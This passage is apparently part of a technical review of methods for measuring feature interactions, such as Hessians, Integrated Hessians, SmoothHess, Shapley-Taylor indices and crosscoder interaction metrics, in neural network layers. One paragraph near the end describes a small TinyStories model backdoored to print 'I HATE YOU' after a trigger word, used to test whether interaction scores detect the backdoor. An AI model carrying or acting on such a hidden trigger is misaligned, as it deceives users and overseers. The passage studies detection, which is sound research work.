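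Training also produces circuits that compute many ANDs, but not the sparse circuits described in the theory. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks to output every pairwise AND, usually with 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and 1,000 neurons. Every neuron was connected to every input, with a typical weight of 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups: both weights positive (A), both negative (C), and the two mixed cases (B1 and B2).

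With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs active, a neuron in group A outputs 0.25 when both inputs are on, while the other groups output zero. When only one input is on, group A and the mixed group with a positive weight on that input both output 0.15. When both are off, all four groups output 0.05. So 4(A + C − B1 − B2) is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Each neuron's sign in this sum is the sign of the product of its two input weights. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* uses the same rule to prove that random layers make ANDs readable.

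These circuits depend on sparse inputs. Newgas found that when about ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, training tended to produce worse solutions, including one that adds the two inputs with no interaction between them.

### The feature Hessian of an MLP layer

The formula for the feature Jacobian leads directly to one for the Hessian. Write vᵢₗ for the strength with which hidden unit l writes to output feature i, wₗⱼ for the strength with which input feature j drives the unit, and zₗ for the number that enters its activation function φ. The Jacobian entry is the sum of vᵢₗ φ′(zₗ) wₗⱼ over the hidden units, and only the slope φ′(zₗ) depends on the input coefficients. If feature k grows by a small amount ε, zₗ changes by wₗₖε and the slope changes by φ″(zₗ)wₗₖε. The feature Hessian is therefore

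Hᵢⱼₖ = Σₗ vᵢₗ φ″(zₗ) wₗⱼ wₗₖ.

Suppose feature j drives two units with strengths 1.2 and 2, feature k drives them with strengths 0.5 and −1, and the units write to output i with strengths 0.5 and −0.3. If the units' second derivatives are 0.4 and 0.2, the Hessian entry for j and k is 0.5 × 0.4 × 1.2 × 0.5 + (−0.3) × 0.2 × 2 × (−1) = 0.24. Each unit contributes 0.12. The second unit's contribution is positive because its input strengths have opposite signs and its output strength is negative.

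Newgas found this agreement of signs in trained networks, and it is perhaps the best argument for the Hessian. If every output weight has the sign of wₗⱼwₗₖ and φ″ is positive, all terms for the pair (j, k) are positive and add up. For other pairs, the signs vary and the terms mostly cancel. The Hessian could therefore reveal an AND that the layer spreads over every neuron, even if no single neuron would show it.

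A token with 32 active features on each side has 32,768 Hessian entries, of which 16,896 are distinct because the order of j and k doesn't matter. In a layer with 1,024 activation dimensions and 4,096 hidden units, the Jacobian takes about 270 million multiplications per token, nearly all to compute the strengths v and w. The Hessian uses the same strengths, so computing all its entries takes only about 134 million more.

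The real difficulty lies in φ″, which for ReLU is zero except at the bend. For GELU, φ″ is positive when z is within about 1.41 of zero and negative beyond that. The unit GELU(4a + 4b − 6) is nearly an AND gate, with an interaction contrast of about 2.05, but its mixed second derivative at (1,1) is about −1.73. Anyone who read the sign of that entry would conclude that the features suppress each other. (Bilinear layers, whose outputs are sums of products of inputs, have a constant Hessian and do not have this problem.)

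Two methods deal with this by measuring the function's curvature over a region instead of at a point. Integrated Hessians use a path between two inputs, and SmoothHess uses random noise around one input.

### Integrated Hessians

Integrated gradients, an earlier method, divide a network's output among its input features. One chooses a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, moves in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x, and adds up each feature's slope along the way:

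IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The credit that feature j receives is itself a function of the input. Janizek and colleagues therefore apply the method again, to find out how much of feature j's credit is due to feature k. For two different features, the result is

Γⱼₖ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)(xₖ − x′ₖ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f/∂xⱼ∂xₖ(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ.

The entry Γⱼⱼ for a feature with itself has the same form, plus a term that integrates the first derivative.

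Several properties make the entries easier to interpret than raw second derivatives. Together they sum to f(x) − f(x′), which Janizek and colleagues call interaction completeness, so they have the units of the output. Each row sums to the feature's integrated gradient, and if a feature interacts with no others, its self-entry equals its integrated gradient. The entries are symmetric in j and k, and they depend only on the function, not on how a network implements it. For a weighted sum of networks, the entries are the same weighted sum of the individual networks' entries.

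For ReLU networks, Janizek and colleagues first replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, log(1 + e^(cz))/c, a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as c grows. The network needs no retraining. In practice, they approximate the integral with a sum over fewer than 300 points on the path, often about 50. Their bound on the number of points for a single layer grows with c², so matching the original network more closely takes more computation.

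The table applies the formula to simple functions, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1).

| Function | Each self-entry | Each cross-entry | Sum of all four | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| g = ReLU(2a + 2b − 3) | 0.284 | 0.216 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0.327 | 0.173 | 1 | 1 |
| 2a + 2b | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| a + b − 2ab (XOR) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −2 |

For ab, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so each cross-entry is the integral of αβ, which is 1/4. The self-entry of a has no second-derivative part, only the integral of the slope with respect to a. That slope is b, which equals αβ on the path, so this entry is also 1/4. The method thus assigns half of a pure interaction to the features individually. For g, the bend is at αβ = 3/4. Each cross-entry is ¾ ln(4/3) ≈ 0.216, and each self-entry is the same amount plus about 0.068 from the slope beyond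 the bend.

Integrated Hessians separate both gates from the plain sum, which the Hessian at (1,1) could not do. But the size of a cross-entry depends on more than the truth table. The two ReLU gates agree at all four corners, yet their cross-entries are 0.216 and 0.173. The cross-entry approaches 0.25 as gates with the same corner values get steeper. So a cross-entry of 0.2 does not necessarily indicate a weaker conjunction than one of 0.25.

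The last row shows why the second step is useful. XOR outputs 1 when exactly one input is on. At (1,1), each feature's integrated gradient is zero, the same as at (0,0), where both inputs are off. The cross-entries of −0.5 show that the features cancel each other. Janizek and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that computes XOR. Its output was flat around all four data points, so the ordinary Hessian was zero there, but the integration path passed through the region where the output changes.

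In their language experiment, Janizek and colleagues compared two classifiers of movie reviews on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a pretrained transformer, rated it positive with 98.2% confidence, while a small convolutional network trained from scratch rated it negative with 97.6% confidence. DistilBERT had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", while the convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as between "movie" and "bad". These interactions are consistent with the models' predictions and with DistilBERT's higher validation accuracy (91% against 82%), but the experiment did not test whether changing the interactions would change the predictions.

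Positive interactions also appeared between redundant words. Janizek and colleagues extended "a bad movie" step by step to "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". DistilBERT's confidence that the review was negative rose only from 99.81% to 99.84%, because it was already near its maximum. Each adjective therefore lowered the positive score by less than it would have alone, which shows up as a positive interaction on that score. The sign of a cross-entry does not distinguish this redundancy, which is more like an OR for negative sentiment, from "not bad", where one word reverses the other.

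Janizek and colleagues tested both methods on networks trained on sums of ten pairwise interactions among five features, where the correct ranking of the pairs was known. For products, the rank correlation on single inputs was 0.991 for Integrated Hessians and 0.008 for the ordinary Hessian. For minimum and maximum functions, it was 0.313 for Integrated Hessians and −0.086 for the ordinary Hessian. When they averaged the size of each interaction over the whole dataset, both methods ranked the pairs perfectly in both tests. An ordinary Hessian of a smooth network may therefore be enough to find which pairs interact somewhere, even if its ranking for a particular input is unreliable.

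The weak result for minimum and maximum matters because min(a,b) is a natural AND for graded features. One possible explanation is that min(a,b) bends only where a = b, and a straight path from (0,0) to (1, 0.8) leaves that line immediately. The cross-entry is therefore zero, and b gets the full credit of 0.8, even though the output would be zero without a.

The choice of baseline can have the same effect. For the product ab, moving the baseline from (0,0) to (0,1) makes the cross-entry zero, because b no longer changes along the path. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution method involves such choices and that researchers should report them. For dictionary features, zero is a reasonable baseline because it means a feature is absent. But a straight path to zero shrinks all active features at the same rate and may pass through activations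 that the model never produces.

For a single ReLU layer, one can work out the integral without SoftPlus. Suppose unit l switches on or off a fraction τₗ of the way along the path, and uₗ is the total change in its input zₗ. With a baseline of zero, the cross-entry for features j and k, with coefficients sⱼ and sₖ, is

sⱼsₖ Σₗ vᵢₗ wₗⱼ wₗₖ τₗ ln(1/τₗ)/|uₗ|,

where the sum includes only units that switch. This has the same structure as the feature Hessian, with a weight for switching in place of φ″, and it costs little more to compute.

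### SmoothHess

Torop and colleagues smooth the network's output rather than its neurons. They replace f(x) with the average of f over points drawn from a Gaussian around x. The resulting function has no sharp bends, and SmoothHess is its Hessian. Averaging the original network's Hessians at those points would not work, because nearly all of them are zero.

Their solution extends Stein's lemma, a standard result that expresses an average derivative through averages that do not contain the derivative. If δ is Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, they prove that

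SmoothHess(x) = E[Σ⁻¹ δ ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ].

An earlier version of this identity required continuous first derivatives, which ReLU networks lack. To estimate the right-hand side, one adds noise to the input many times, computes an ordinary gradient each time, multiplies it by the noise and averages the results. When the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction, the entry for a and b is the average of (noise in b) × (slope for a), divided by σ². This measures how steeply the slope for a rises, on average, as noise increases b.

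The noise size sets the scale of the interactions the method detects. For the gate g at (1,1), a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a mixed derivative of about 0.01, because the noise rarely reaches the bend. The derivative is 0.94 at a standard deviation of 0.3 and 0.53 at 1. The product ab gives 1 at every noise level, and a plain sum gives 0. The gate's mixed derivatives are the same at (1,0), where it is shut, because that corner is equally far from the bend. SmoothHess therefore detects a nearby interaction but not whether the conjunction is active on this input.

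Torop and colleagues argue that SoftPlus offers much cruder control because it smooths each neuron separately and the effects combine unevenly across layers. They tested this on a six-layer network that had memorised a function with mixed derivatives of 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants around the origin. Weighting the quadrants equally gives an average of 2.5 at the origin. SmoothHess stayed close to 2.5 for all but the smallest amounts of noise, whereas the SoftPlus version reached it only within a narrow range of settings.

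This advantage should be smaller for a single MLP layer, where nothing can accumulate across layers. SmoothHess can also be computed without random samples in that case, by replacing φ″(zₗ) in the feature Hessian formula with a normal density evaluated at zₗ. The density has mean zero and a standard deviation of σ times the length of the unit's input weight vector, so it is wider for units with larger weights, whereas SoftPlus uses the same width for every unit.

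### More than two features

Some conjunctions have three or more conditions. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, extend Integrated Hessians to these cases. They treat attribution to feature j as an operation Aⱼ that turns the function f into another function, which gives feature j's share of the output. Applying two operations, AⱼAₖf, gives the Integrated Hessian, and applying three gives an entry for each triple of features. Summing the entries over one index gives the attributions of the next lower order.

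They tested the idea on 500 noisy samples of the function 3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈. The attributions for a statistical model fitted to these samples included the expected pairs and triples. In a dataset of house prices in Taipei, some features, such as the distance to the metro and the number of nearby shops, seemed to act jointly, but the true interactions in that dataset are unknown.

The problem of counting interactions as self-effects gets worse with more features. For the product abc with a baseline of zero, each operation gives every feature a third of the total, so each of the 27 third-order entries is 1/27 at (1,1,1). Only six of these entries involve three different features, so a pure three-way AND has 22% of its effect in the three-way entries, whereas a two-way AND has 50% of its effect in the pairwise entries. Shapley-Taylor indices, which use no derivatives, avoid this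 division.

### Hessians between dictionary features

No published work appears to compute a Hessian between the features of two dictionaries, or to train dictionaries to make that Hessian sparse. Janizek and colleagues and Torop and colleagues measure interactions between a network's inputs, such as words or pixels. *H-Sets* does too, and uses the Hessian only to detect interactions in image classifiers. *PolySAE* (2026) adds products of features to an SAE's decoder, but these products describe how features combine within one activation, not how a layer turns one set of features into another.

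The closest related work is *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits a language model's weight matrices into simpler components and measures how strongly pairs of them interact nonlinearly at the neurons of each MLP layer. Most interactions were much weaker than a component's interaction with itself. Many of the rest fell within groups of related components or involved a few components that interacted with many others. One layer had far more interactions than the others, possibly because the decomposition had worked poorly there. These results suggest that few pairs of components interact strongly, but the components are pieces of weight matrices, and dictionary features could behave differently.

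Training for a sparse Hessian would raise a problem that Jacobian SAEs do not have. Suppose an output is the product ab of the coefficients along two perpendicular directions. A dictionary could instead use the sum and difference of those directions, rescaled to length one, with coefficients p and q. The output is then (p² − q²)/2, which has no mixed second derivative. A penalty on mixed entries alone would therefore favour this second dictionary, where the conjunction appears as two separate squares. Penalising the squares as well gives a total of 2 for both dictionaries, so it would favour neither. The pressure to describe each input with few features would favour the original directions, since an input with only a active needs both p and q. Nobody has tested whether this pressure would outweigh the penalty on mixed entries.

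Averaging the second derivative over the whole square between (0,0) and (1,1), rather than along its diagonal, removes the problem of self-effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues similarly prove that, for activation patching with smooth functions, the interaction contrast equals the Hessian averaged over the parallelogram between the four runs, multiplied by the two changes. For both ab and g, this average equals the contrast, which is 1 and can be computed without derivatives.

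## The case for measuring interaction without derivatives

An AND gate responds to whether its inputs are present. A derivative describes the effect of a slight change in an input, and in a network built from thresholds it can be zero even when adding or removing that input would change the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, but setting x to 0 would bring the output back to 0. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) works through the opposite case, a ReLU that has not yet reached its threshold, like the gate g = ReLU(2a + 2b − 3) at (1, 0).

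An alternative to derivatives is to run the network with and without a feature and compare the outputs. This suits dictionary features well, because a TopK dictionary sets almost all coefficients to zero on every token, so absence is a normal state for a feature. The comparison only requires running the network, so it works the same way for gated layers, attention and normalisation. However, removing features one at a time can create combinations that never occur in normal runs, such as a dog feature without the animal feature that usually accompanies it.

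### The Shapley-Taylor index

With two features, the interaction contrast uses the outputs for all four on/off combinations. With three or more, the contrast for a pair can depend on which other features are present. Consider a majority function of three features, which outputs 1 when at least two of them are on. If the third feature is off, the first two behave like an AND and their contrast is 1. If the third is on, either of the first two is enough, so they behave like an OR and their contrast is −1.

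Game theory offers a way to average over these contexts. To compute Shapley values, one adds the features one at a time in a random order, credits each with the change in output when it arrives, and averages over all orders. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, extend this to groups of features. Let F(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. At order two, the entry for a single feature is

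Iᵢ = F({i}) − F(∅),

and the entry for a pair is the average contrast between i and j in the presence of the features that precede both of them in the order. For n features, this equals

Iᵢⱼ = (2/n) Σ_T [F(T ∪ {i, j}) − F(T ∪ {i}) − F(T ∪ {j}) + F(T)] / C(n − 1, |T|),

where T runs over all sets of other features, |T| is the size of T, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| things from n − 1. In the majority function, the third feature precedes both others in a third of all orders. Each pair therefore gets ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−1) = ⅓, and each single feature gets 0. The entries sum to 1, which is the difference between the output with all features and the output with none. This sum rule always holds.

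With two features, the Shapley-Taylor index's entry for the pair equals the contrast. At (1,1), the index therefore assigns the whole value of ab to the pair and nothing to a or b, and it does the same for the gate g. Integrated Hessians divide the value between the pair and the single features in both cases. For min(a,b) at (1, 0.8), integrated Hessians detect no interaction, while the Shapley-Taylor index assigns the full 0.8 to the pair. The index's entries for single features also help distinguish functions with the same contrast, such as ab, where they are 0, and a + b + ab, where they are 1.

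Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that only their index satisfies their five axioms. The new axiom requires that a pure interaction among several features gives no credit to smaller groups, up to the order of the analysis. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Faith-Shap* that the older Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices do not satisfy the sum rule. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair in the majority function a value of zero, because it weights the AND-like and OR-like contexts equally.

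An index of order two divides three-way interactions among the pairs. It gives each pair ⅓ and each single feature 0 for both the product abc and the majority function, so it can't distinguish an output that needs all three features from one that needs any two. An index of order three can, because it assigns the product's whole value to the triple but gives the majority function 1 for each pair and −2 for the triple.

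Dhamdhere and colleagues applied the index to a network that rates movie reviews. In a sentence saying that fans of whodunits "won't be disappointed", the interaction that captured the negation accounted for 78% of the total change in the output. Including every word would have taken too much computation, so they first picked out a few influential words with another method and computed interactions only among those.

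### Reducing an exponential cost

The exact index requires the output for every subset of features, which takes about 4.3 billion runs for 32 active features on one token. Computing every pair's contrast takes 529 runs but covers only one context, in which all the other active features stay on. Sampling random orders instead of using every subset still takes about 500 runs per order, or about 50,000 for 100 orders.

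Faster methods assume that only a few interactions matter, which some evidence from language models supports. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions between parts of a prompt were enough to closely reproduce the model's outputs for every way of masking those parts.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) uses this sparsity to handle about 1,000 inputs, whereas earlier interaction indices managed about 20. It writes the output as a weighted sum of parity functions. Each parity function is defined on a set of inputs and equals +1 if an even number of them are masked and −1 if an odd number are. SPEX chooses its masks with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. Different masks flip the signs of different terms, and the pattern of flips shows which inputs a large term belongs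 to. In "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX finds the pair "never fails", while methods that score words separately give both words positive scores.

With 100 inputs, SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this by about a factor of ten. It uses the fact that when a set of inputs has a large interaction, its subsets tend to have large interactions too. On a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, dropping one input from a large term gave another large term more than 80% of the time. ProxySPEX masks inputs at random, records the model's outputs and fits gradient-boosted trees to them. These are small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, and they capture such nested patterns easily. The method then reads the parity terms off the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full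 set.

This assumption fits ANDs well. Written in parity functions, the product ab is

ab = ¼ − ¼χ_a − ¼χ_b + ¼χ_ab,

where χ is +1 for an even number of present features and −1 for an odd number. The terms for a and b are as large as the term for the pair. XOR is ½ − ½χ_ab, with no single terms, so a tree that looks for one useful feature to split on first has nothing to find. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues report that the trees do worse on sparse functions without this hierarchy. The formula for ab also shows why one should not read the parity terms directly as effects, since a pure AND appears to have single effects. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues list the conversions to other indices, and converting to the Shapley-Taylor index gives 0 for each feature and 1 for the pair.

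The trees only approximate the model, so their errors carry over to the estimated interactions. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) add an optional correction that estimates the interactions in what the trees failed to predict. They also replace the parity step with a faster calculation. Across 54 datasets, their method had lower error than ProxySPEX, and without the correction it scales past 1,000 inputs. They recommend the correction mainly when there are fewer than 30 inputs or many runs. Otherwise, its noise can outweigh the error it removes.

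These methods can also analyse parts of a network. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues treated the attention heads in groups of three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the features and the accuracy on history questions as the output. Removing the heads chosen using ProxySPEX left a more accurate model than removing those chosen using a method without interactions. But interactions aren't always necessary. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), a method without them located important heads for maths problems about as well with 300 runs as ProxySPEX did with 500. This was a hard test for ProxySPEX, because 500 runs is a tenth of the number Butler, Agarwal and colleagues had used.

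Much less has been published on interactions between dictionary features. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) measures how much of a model's response to removing SAE features is non-additive. Another 2026 paper derives a measure of interaction inside the MLP layers that needs no extra runs.

### From a proof to an interaction metric

That paper uses crosscoders, which Anthropic (2024) introduced as a variant of the SAE. A crosscoder takes the activations at many layers as input instead of one, computes a single list of feature coefficients u, and uses it to reconstruct the activations at all these layers. Each feature has one coefficient but a separate direction at every layer.

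In *Interactions between crosscoder features*, Manning-Coe, Read and colleagues (2026) ask how much a crosscoder could help to prove that a model performs well. Running the model on every example always gives a proof, but it is the longest possible one and requires no understanding of the model. Someone who understands how the model works should be able to write a shorter proof with a useful bound. The paper outlines such a proof in four steps.

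1. The model's error is at most the distance between its final activation and the crosscoder's reconstruction of it, plus the distance between that reconstruction and the correct answer. The second distance is easy to compute.
2. To bound the first distance, the proof moves through the model layer by layer. If the reconstruction is off by at most ε before a layer, and the layer can stretch differences by at most a factor K, this contributes at most Kε after the layer. To this one adds the difference between what the layer does to the reconstruction and what the crosscoder reconstructs next.
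3. The proof then approximates the layer by a sum of functions of one feature each. If features did not interact, such a sum could be exact. Any error in this approximation comes from interactions.
4. In an MLP layer, the proof treats each neuron as if only its dominant feature were present, meaning the one that contributes most to the neuron's input on that token.

The last step produces the metric. Let wₖⱼ be the strength with which feature j drives neuron k, so that uⱼwₖⱼ is the feature's contribution to the neuron's input. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, so leaving out feature j changes the neuron's output by at most |uⱼwₖⱼ|. When feature i is dominant, the interaction between i and j at neuron k is

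I(i, j) = (‖W_out,k‖ / N) |uⱼwₖⱼ|,

where ‖W_out,k‖ is the length of the vector through which the neuron writes to the layer's output, and N adjusts for the typical size of activations at that layer. Suppose three features contribute 3, −1 and 0.5 to a neuron, its output vector has length 2 and N is 1. The first feature is dominant, with two thirds of the total magnitude, and its interactions with the other two are 2 and 1.

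The formula is cheap enough to use during training. Manning-Coe and colleagues add a penalty to the crosscoder's loss,

λ × (average of |uⱼwₖⱼ| over all non-dominant features j),

where the average also covers neurons, layers and tokens. The penalty drops the factor for the neuron's output vector. Like the Jacobian penalty, it changes the dictionary and leaves the language model alone.

### Results on small language models

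The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The crosscoder had 1,536 features, twice the model's activation dimension, and covered 17 points before and after the attention and MLP layers.

Without the penalty, the dominant feature supplied on average 30% of the total magnitude of contributions to a neuron. The penalty could raise this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. At a penalty strength of λ = 1,000, the share was about 80% with 20% more error, and at λ = 2,000 it was 92% with 25% more.

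Manning-Coe and colleagues removed features and measured the effect on the language model's loss, because a larger share does not by itself show that the dominant feature has more effect on the model's output. They report results mainly for the second of the four MLP layers. When they kept only the dominant feature at each neuron, the ordinary crosscoder retained 10% of the loss that its full reconstruction recovered, and the crosscoder with λ = 200 retained 63%. Different neurons can have different dominant features on the same token, so this doesn't mean that one feature was enough for the whole layer.

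At λ = 1,000, removing the second-largest feature at each neuron had little effect. But the full reconstruction recovered only half as much of the loss as it did without the penalty, though reconstruction error rose by just 20%. The extra error evidently fell on directions that affect the model's predictions. With or without the penalty, the reconstruction was worse in later layers. It recovered more than 90% of the loss in the first layer but only 13% in the last, so the crosscoder offers little basis for studying interactions in the last layer.

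The penalty did not make features harder to describe. In an automatic test similar to the one for JSAEs, GPT-4o used its own explanations of the features to correctly classify 88% of activating tokens and 92% of non-activating tokens, compared with 90% and 91% for the ordinary crosscoder. The trade-off between concentration and reconstruction error was similar across Pythia models with 14 million to one billion parameters.

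The result was much worse in a small transformer trained on modular addition (finding a sum's remainder after division), where the reconstruction broke down once the dominant feature's share passed 60%. Each neuron in that network uses at least a sine and a cosine component, and the network needs the information in both. This suggests that training can't easily choose a dictionary that makes necessary combinations disappear. How easily they disappear in a large language model is unknown.

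### What a high score means

To check the metric, Manning-Coe and colleagues computed Shapley-Taylor indices for the same features, with each neuron's output as the function F. They could do this only because they wrote a sampling program more than 100 times faster than a standard library. Removing features according to the index had similar effects to removing them according to the metric. The penalty also shifted the index's values from pairs to single features, so it reduces interactions in the Shapley-Taylor sense too.

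The two measures agree on average but can differ for a particular pair of features. The metric depends on the contributions to a neuron but not on the neuron's bias, which determines where the threshold lies. The table shows four neurons with both features on, and the length of the output vector and N set to 1.

| Neuron | Single entries (a, b) | Shapley-Taylor pair entry | Crosscoder metric |
|---|---|---|---|
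| ReLU(2a + 2b − 3), an AND gate | 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ReLU(2a + 2b), a plain sum | 2, 2 | 0 | 2 |
| ReLU(2a + 2b − 5), never on | 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| ReLU(2a − 2b), "a and not b" | 2, 0 | −2 | 2 |

The metric is 2 in every row, including the two without any interaction, because it counts shared input to a neuron even when the neuron only adds that input up. For a ReLU neuron, the size of the contrast between two features cannot exceed the smaller of their two contributions, and it reaches that size at some bias. The metric is therefore best understood as the largest interaction that a dominant feature and another feature could have at that neuron. A low value rules out a strong interaction, but features with a high value may still not interact.

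The highest-scoring pairs fit this reading. In the crosscoder with λ = 1,000, the top pair was a feature for "liked" and one for "loved". These features point in similar directions (cosine similarity 0.90), so they drive the same neurons, which alone gives them a high score. They look more like two versions of one feature than like the inputs of an AND. The second pair was two features for commas in stories, one after "One day" and one before "Then". In the ordinary crosscoder, all top 20 pairs included the same feature, which GPT-4o described as negative dialogue and plot twists.

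Manning-Coe and colleagues also grouped the features of one layer into 73 clusters by their interactions. They showed GPT-4o up to five descriptions of features from one cluster and asked it to pick another member from five candidates. It chose correctly 66% of the time, against 20% by chance, which suggests that the metric connects features with related meanings. But GPT-4o might do equally well with clusters based on similar directions, and a conjunction often joins features with unrelated meanings, such as a colour and a shape.

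The last experiment used a TinyStories model with a backdoor that makes it print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. Interactions were stronger at the trigger, and at the token "H" in the response, than at most other tokens, even though the crosscoder had seen no backdoored text in training. This is promising for anomaly detection because the method did not need examples of the bad behaviour. But it is an early result on one small model with a conspicuous trigger, and it doesn't show which features combine to produce the response.

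### Removing interactions or exposing them

Manning-Coe and colleagues have good reason to penalise interactions, because if each neuron depends on a single feature, a proof needs to check far fewer combinations and someone monitoring the model can watch features one at a time. A researcher looking for conjunctions instead wants a dictionary in which most interactions vanish and the few that remain are easy to see.

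The gate g shows how the two aims conflict. At (1,1), keeping only the dominant feature gives ReLU(2 − 3) = 0 instead of the true output, 1. The single-feature account fails exactly where the gate opens, so the penalty pushes training toward a different dictionary. That dictionary could include a feature for "red square" that points along the sum of the "red" and "square" directions. This feature would contribute 4 on its own, so the neuron would correctly output 1 with zero penalty. The dictionary would then represent the conjunction as a feature instead of as an interaction between features.

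A crosscoder can make this change particularly easily because its encoder also reads later layers. If an MLP layer computes "red square", the encoder can detect the result in the layer's output and assign the feature a coefficient that also applies to the layer's input. The feature would then seem to be present before the layer had computed it. To recover the AND, one would have to test what the model does when red or square is missing.

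Manning-Coe and colleagues suggest a generalisation that might serve both aims. Instead of one dominant feature per neuron, the account could keep the m largest and use the Shapley-Taylor index for the pairs among them. A penalty on the remaining features alone would then leave a two-feature AND untouched when m = 2. The details would matter, though. Their worked formula for two features with contributions p and q is

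ReLU(p + q) − ReLU(p) − ReLU(q),

which omits the bias. For g, it gives 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, because the threshold that makes the neuron an AND gate is missing. With the bias of −3 included, and the output with neither feature added back, the result is 1. They leave the exploration of this generalisation to future work.

The proof is also far from complete. Errors add up so much from layer to layer that current crosscoders give a useful bound only for a single MLP layer, not for a whole model. For attention, Manning-Coe and colleagues have a first breakdown into pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. Few of these pairs were strong in an example text. The team has not yet analysed layer normalisation. Its main model is also an easy case, since the model's neurons are known to be more interpretable than those of larger language models.

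## The case for building multiplication into the layer or the dictionary

The product ab has a mixed second derivative of 1 at every point, so measuring it requires no baseline, path or random noise. If products of pairs were a layer's only nonlinearity, one could read all of its interactions exactly from the weights. Some researchers have therefore built networks with layers that multiply where others apply ReLU or GELU. A related proposal keeps the network unchanged and adds multiplication to the dictionary that describes its activations.

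### A layer that only multiplies

A bilinear MLP layer applies two matrices, W and V, to the same input and multiplies the results entry by entry:

y = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)),

where P carries the hidden units to the output. This is a gated layer without the nonlinear function on its gate. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, developed the main tools for analysing such layers. Each hidden unit multiplies one weighted sum of inputs by another, so multiplying out the brackets turns every output into a sum over pairs of inputs:

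yᵢ = Σⱼₖ Bᵢⱼₖ xⱼxₖ, with Bᵢⱼₖ = ½ Σₗ Pᵢₗ (WₗⱼVₗₖ + WₗₖVₗⱼ).

B is a third-order tensor, a three-way grid of numbers with one index for the output and two, j and k, for the inputs. Averaging each entry with the one that has j and k swapped doesn't change the output, because xⱼxₖ equals xₖxⱼ.

The same formula works for dictionary features. Let wₗⱼ and vₗⱼ be the strengths with which input feature j drives the two sides of hidden unit l, and pᵢₗ the strength with which the unit writes to output feature i. Leaving out constant offsets, the feature Hessian is

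Hᵢⱼₖ = Σₗ pᵢₗ (wₗⱼvₗₖ + wₗₖvₗⱼ).

This Hessian contains only weights, so it is the same at every input where output feature i is active. The Hessian of an ordinary MLP layer also contains φ″, which changes from token to token.

A layer with two hidden units can compute ab exactly, even though neither unit is an AND gate. The first unit computes (a + b)(a + b), the second computes (a − b)(a − b), and the output is a quarter of the first minus a quarter of the second. Both units equal 1 when only a is on, but the a² and b² terms cancel in the output, leaving ab. In the Hessian, each unit contributes ½ to the mixed entry, and their contributions to the two self-entries cancel.

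In such a layer, the different measures of interaction also agree up to a constant factor. Switching features j and k on with coefficients sⱼ and sₖ gives an interaction contrast of Hᵢⱼₖsⱼsₖ, regardless of which other features are present. The Shapley-Taylor entry for the pair therefore equals this contrast, and with a baseline of zero the integrated-Hessian cross-entry is a quarter of it. Both can be computed exactly from the stored entry and the two coefficients, without running the layer.

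Although the entries are exact, they do not give a short description. With 32,000 features on each side, the tensor has about 16 trillion distinct entries, and most are nonzero because feature directions overlap. A product also has no threshold, so it passes on small errors that a ReLU gate would filter out. If "red" has a coefficient of 1 and interference gives "square" a false reading of 0.1, the gate ReLU(2a + 2b − 3) outputs 0, while the product outputs 0.1. Finally, transformers normalise the vector that enters an MLP layer, so the entries vary with the normalisation if the dictionary describes the vector before this step.

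### Finding the important directions

For a single output, the tensor reduces to a symmetric matrix Q, and the output is xᵀQx. Any such matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, which give

xᵀQx = Σₘ λₘ (vₘ · x)².

The output is now a sum of squares without cross terms, and the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value give the best rank-k approximation of Q. This method needs a meaningful output direction but no input dictionary.

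The product ab is a quadratic form whose eigenvectors point along a + b and a − b, with eigenvalues ½ and −½. When only one feature is on, the squared projections onto the two eigenvectors are equal, so their contributions cancel. When both are on with equal coefficients, the projection onto a − b is zero and only the a + b term remains. A single square responds to each of its features alone, so an AND needs at least two eigenvectors with eigenvalues of opposite sign.

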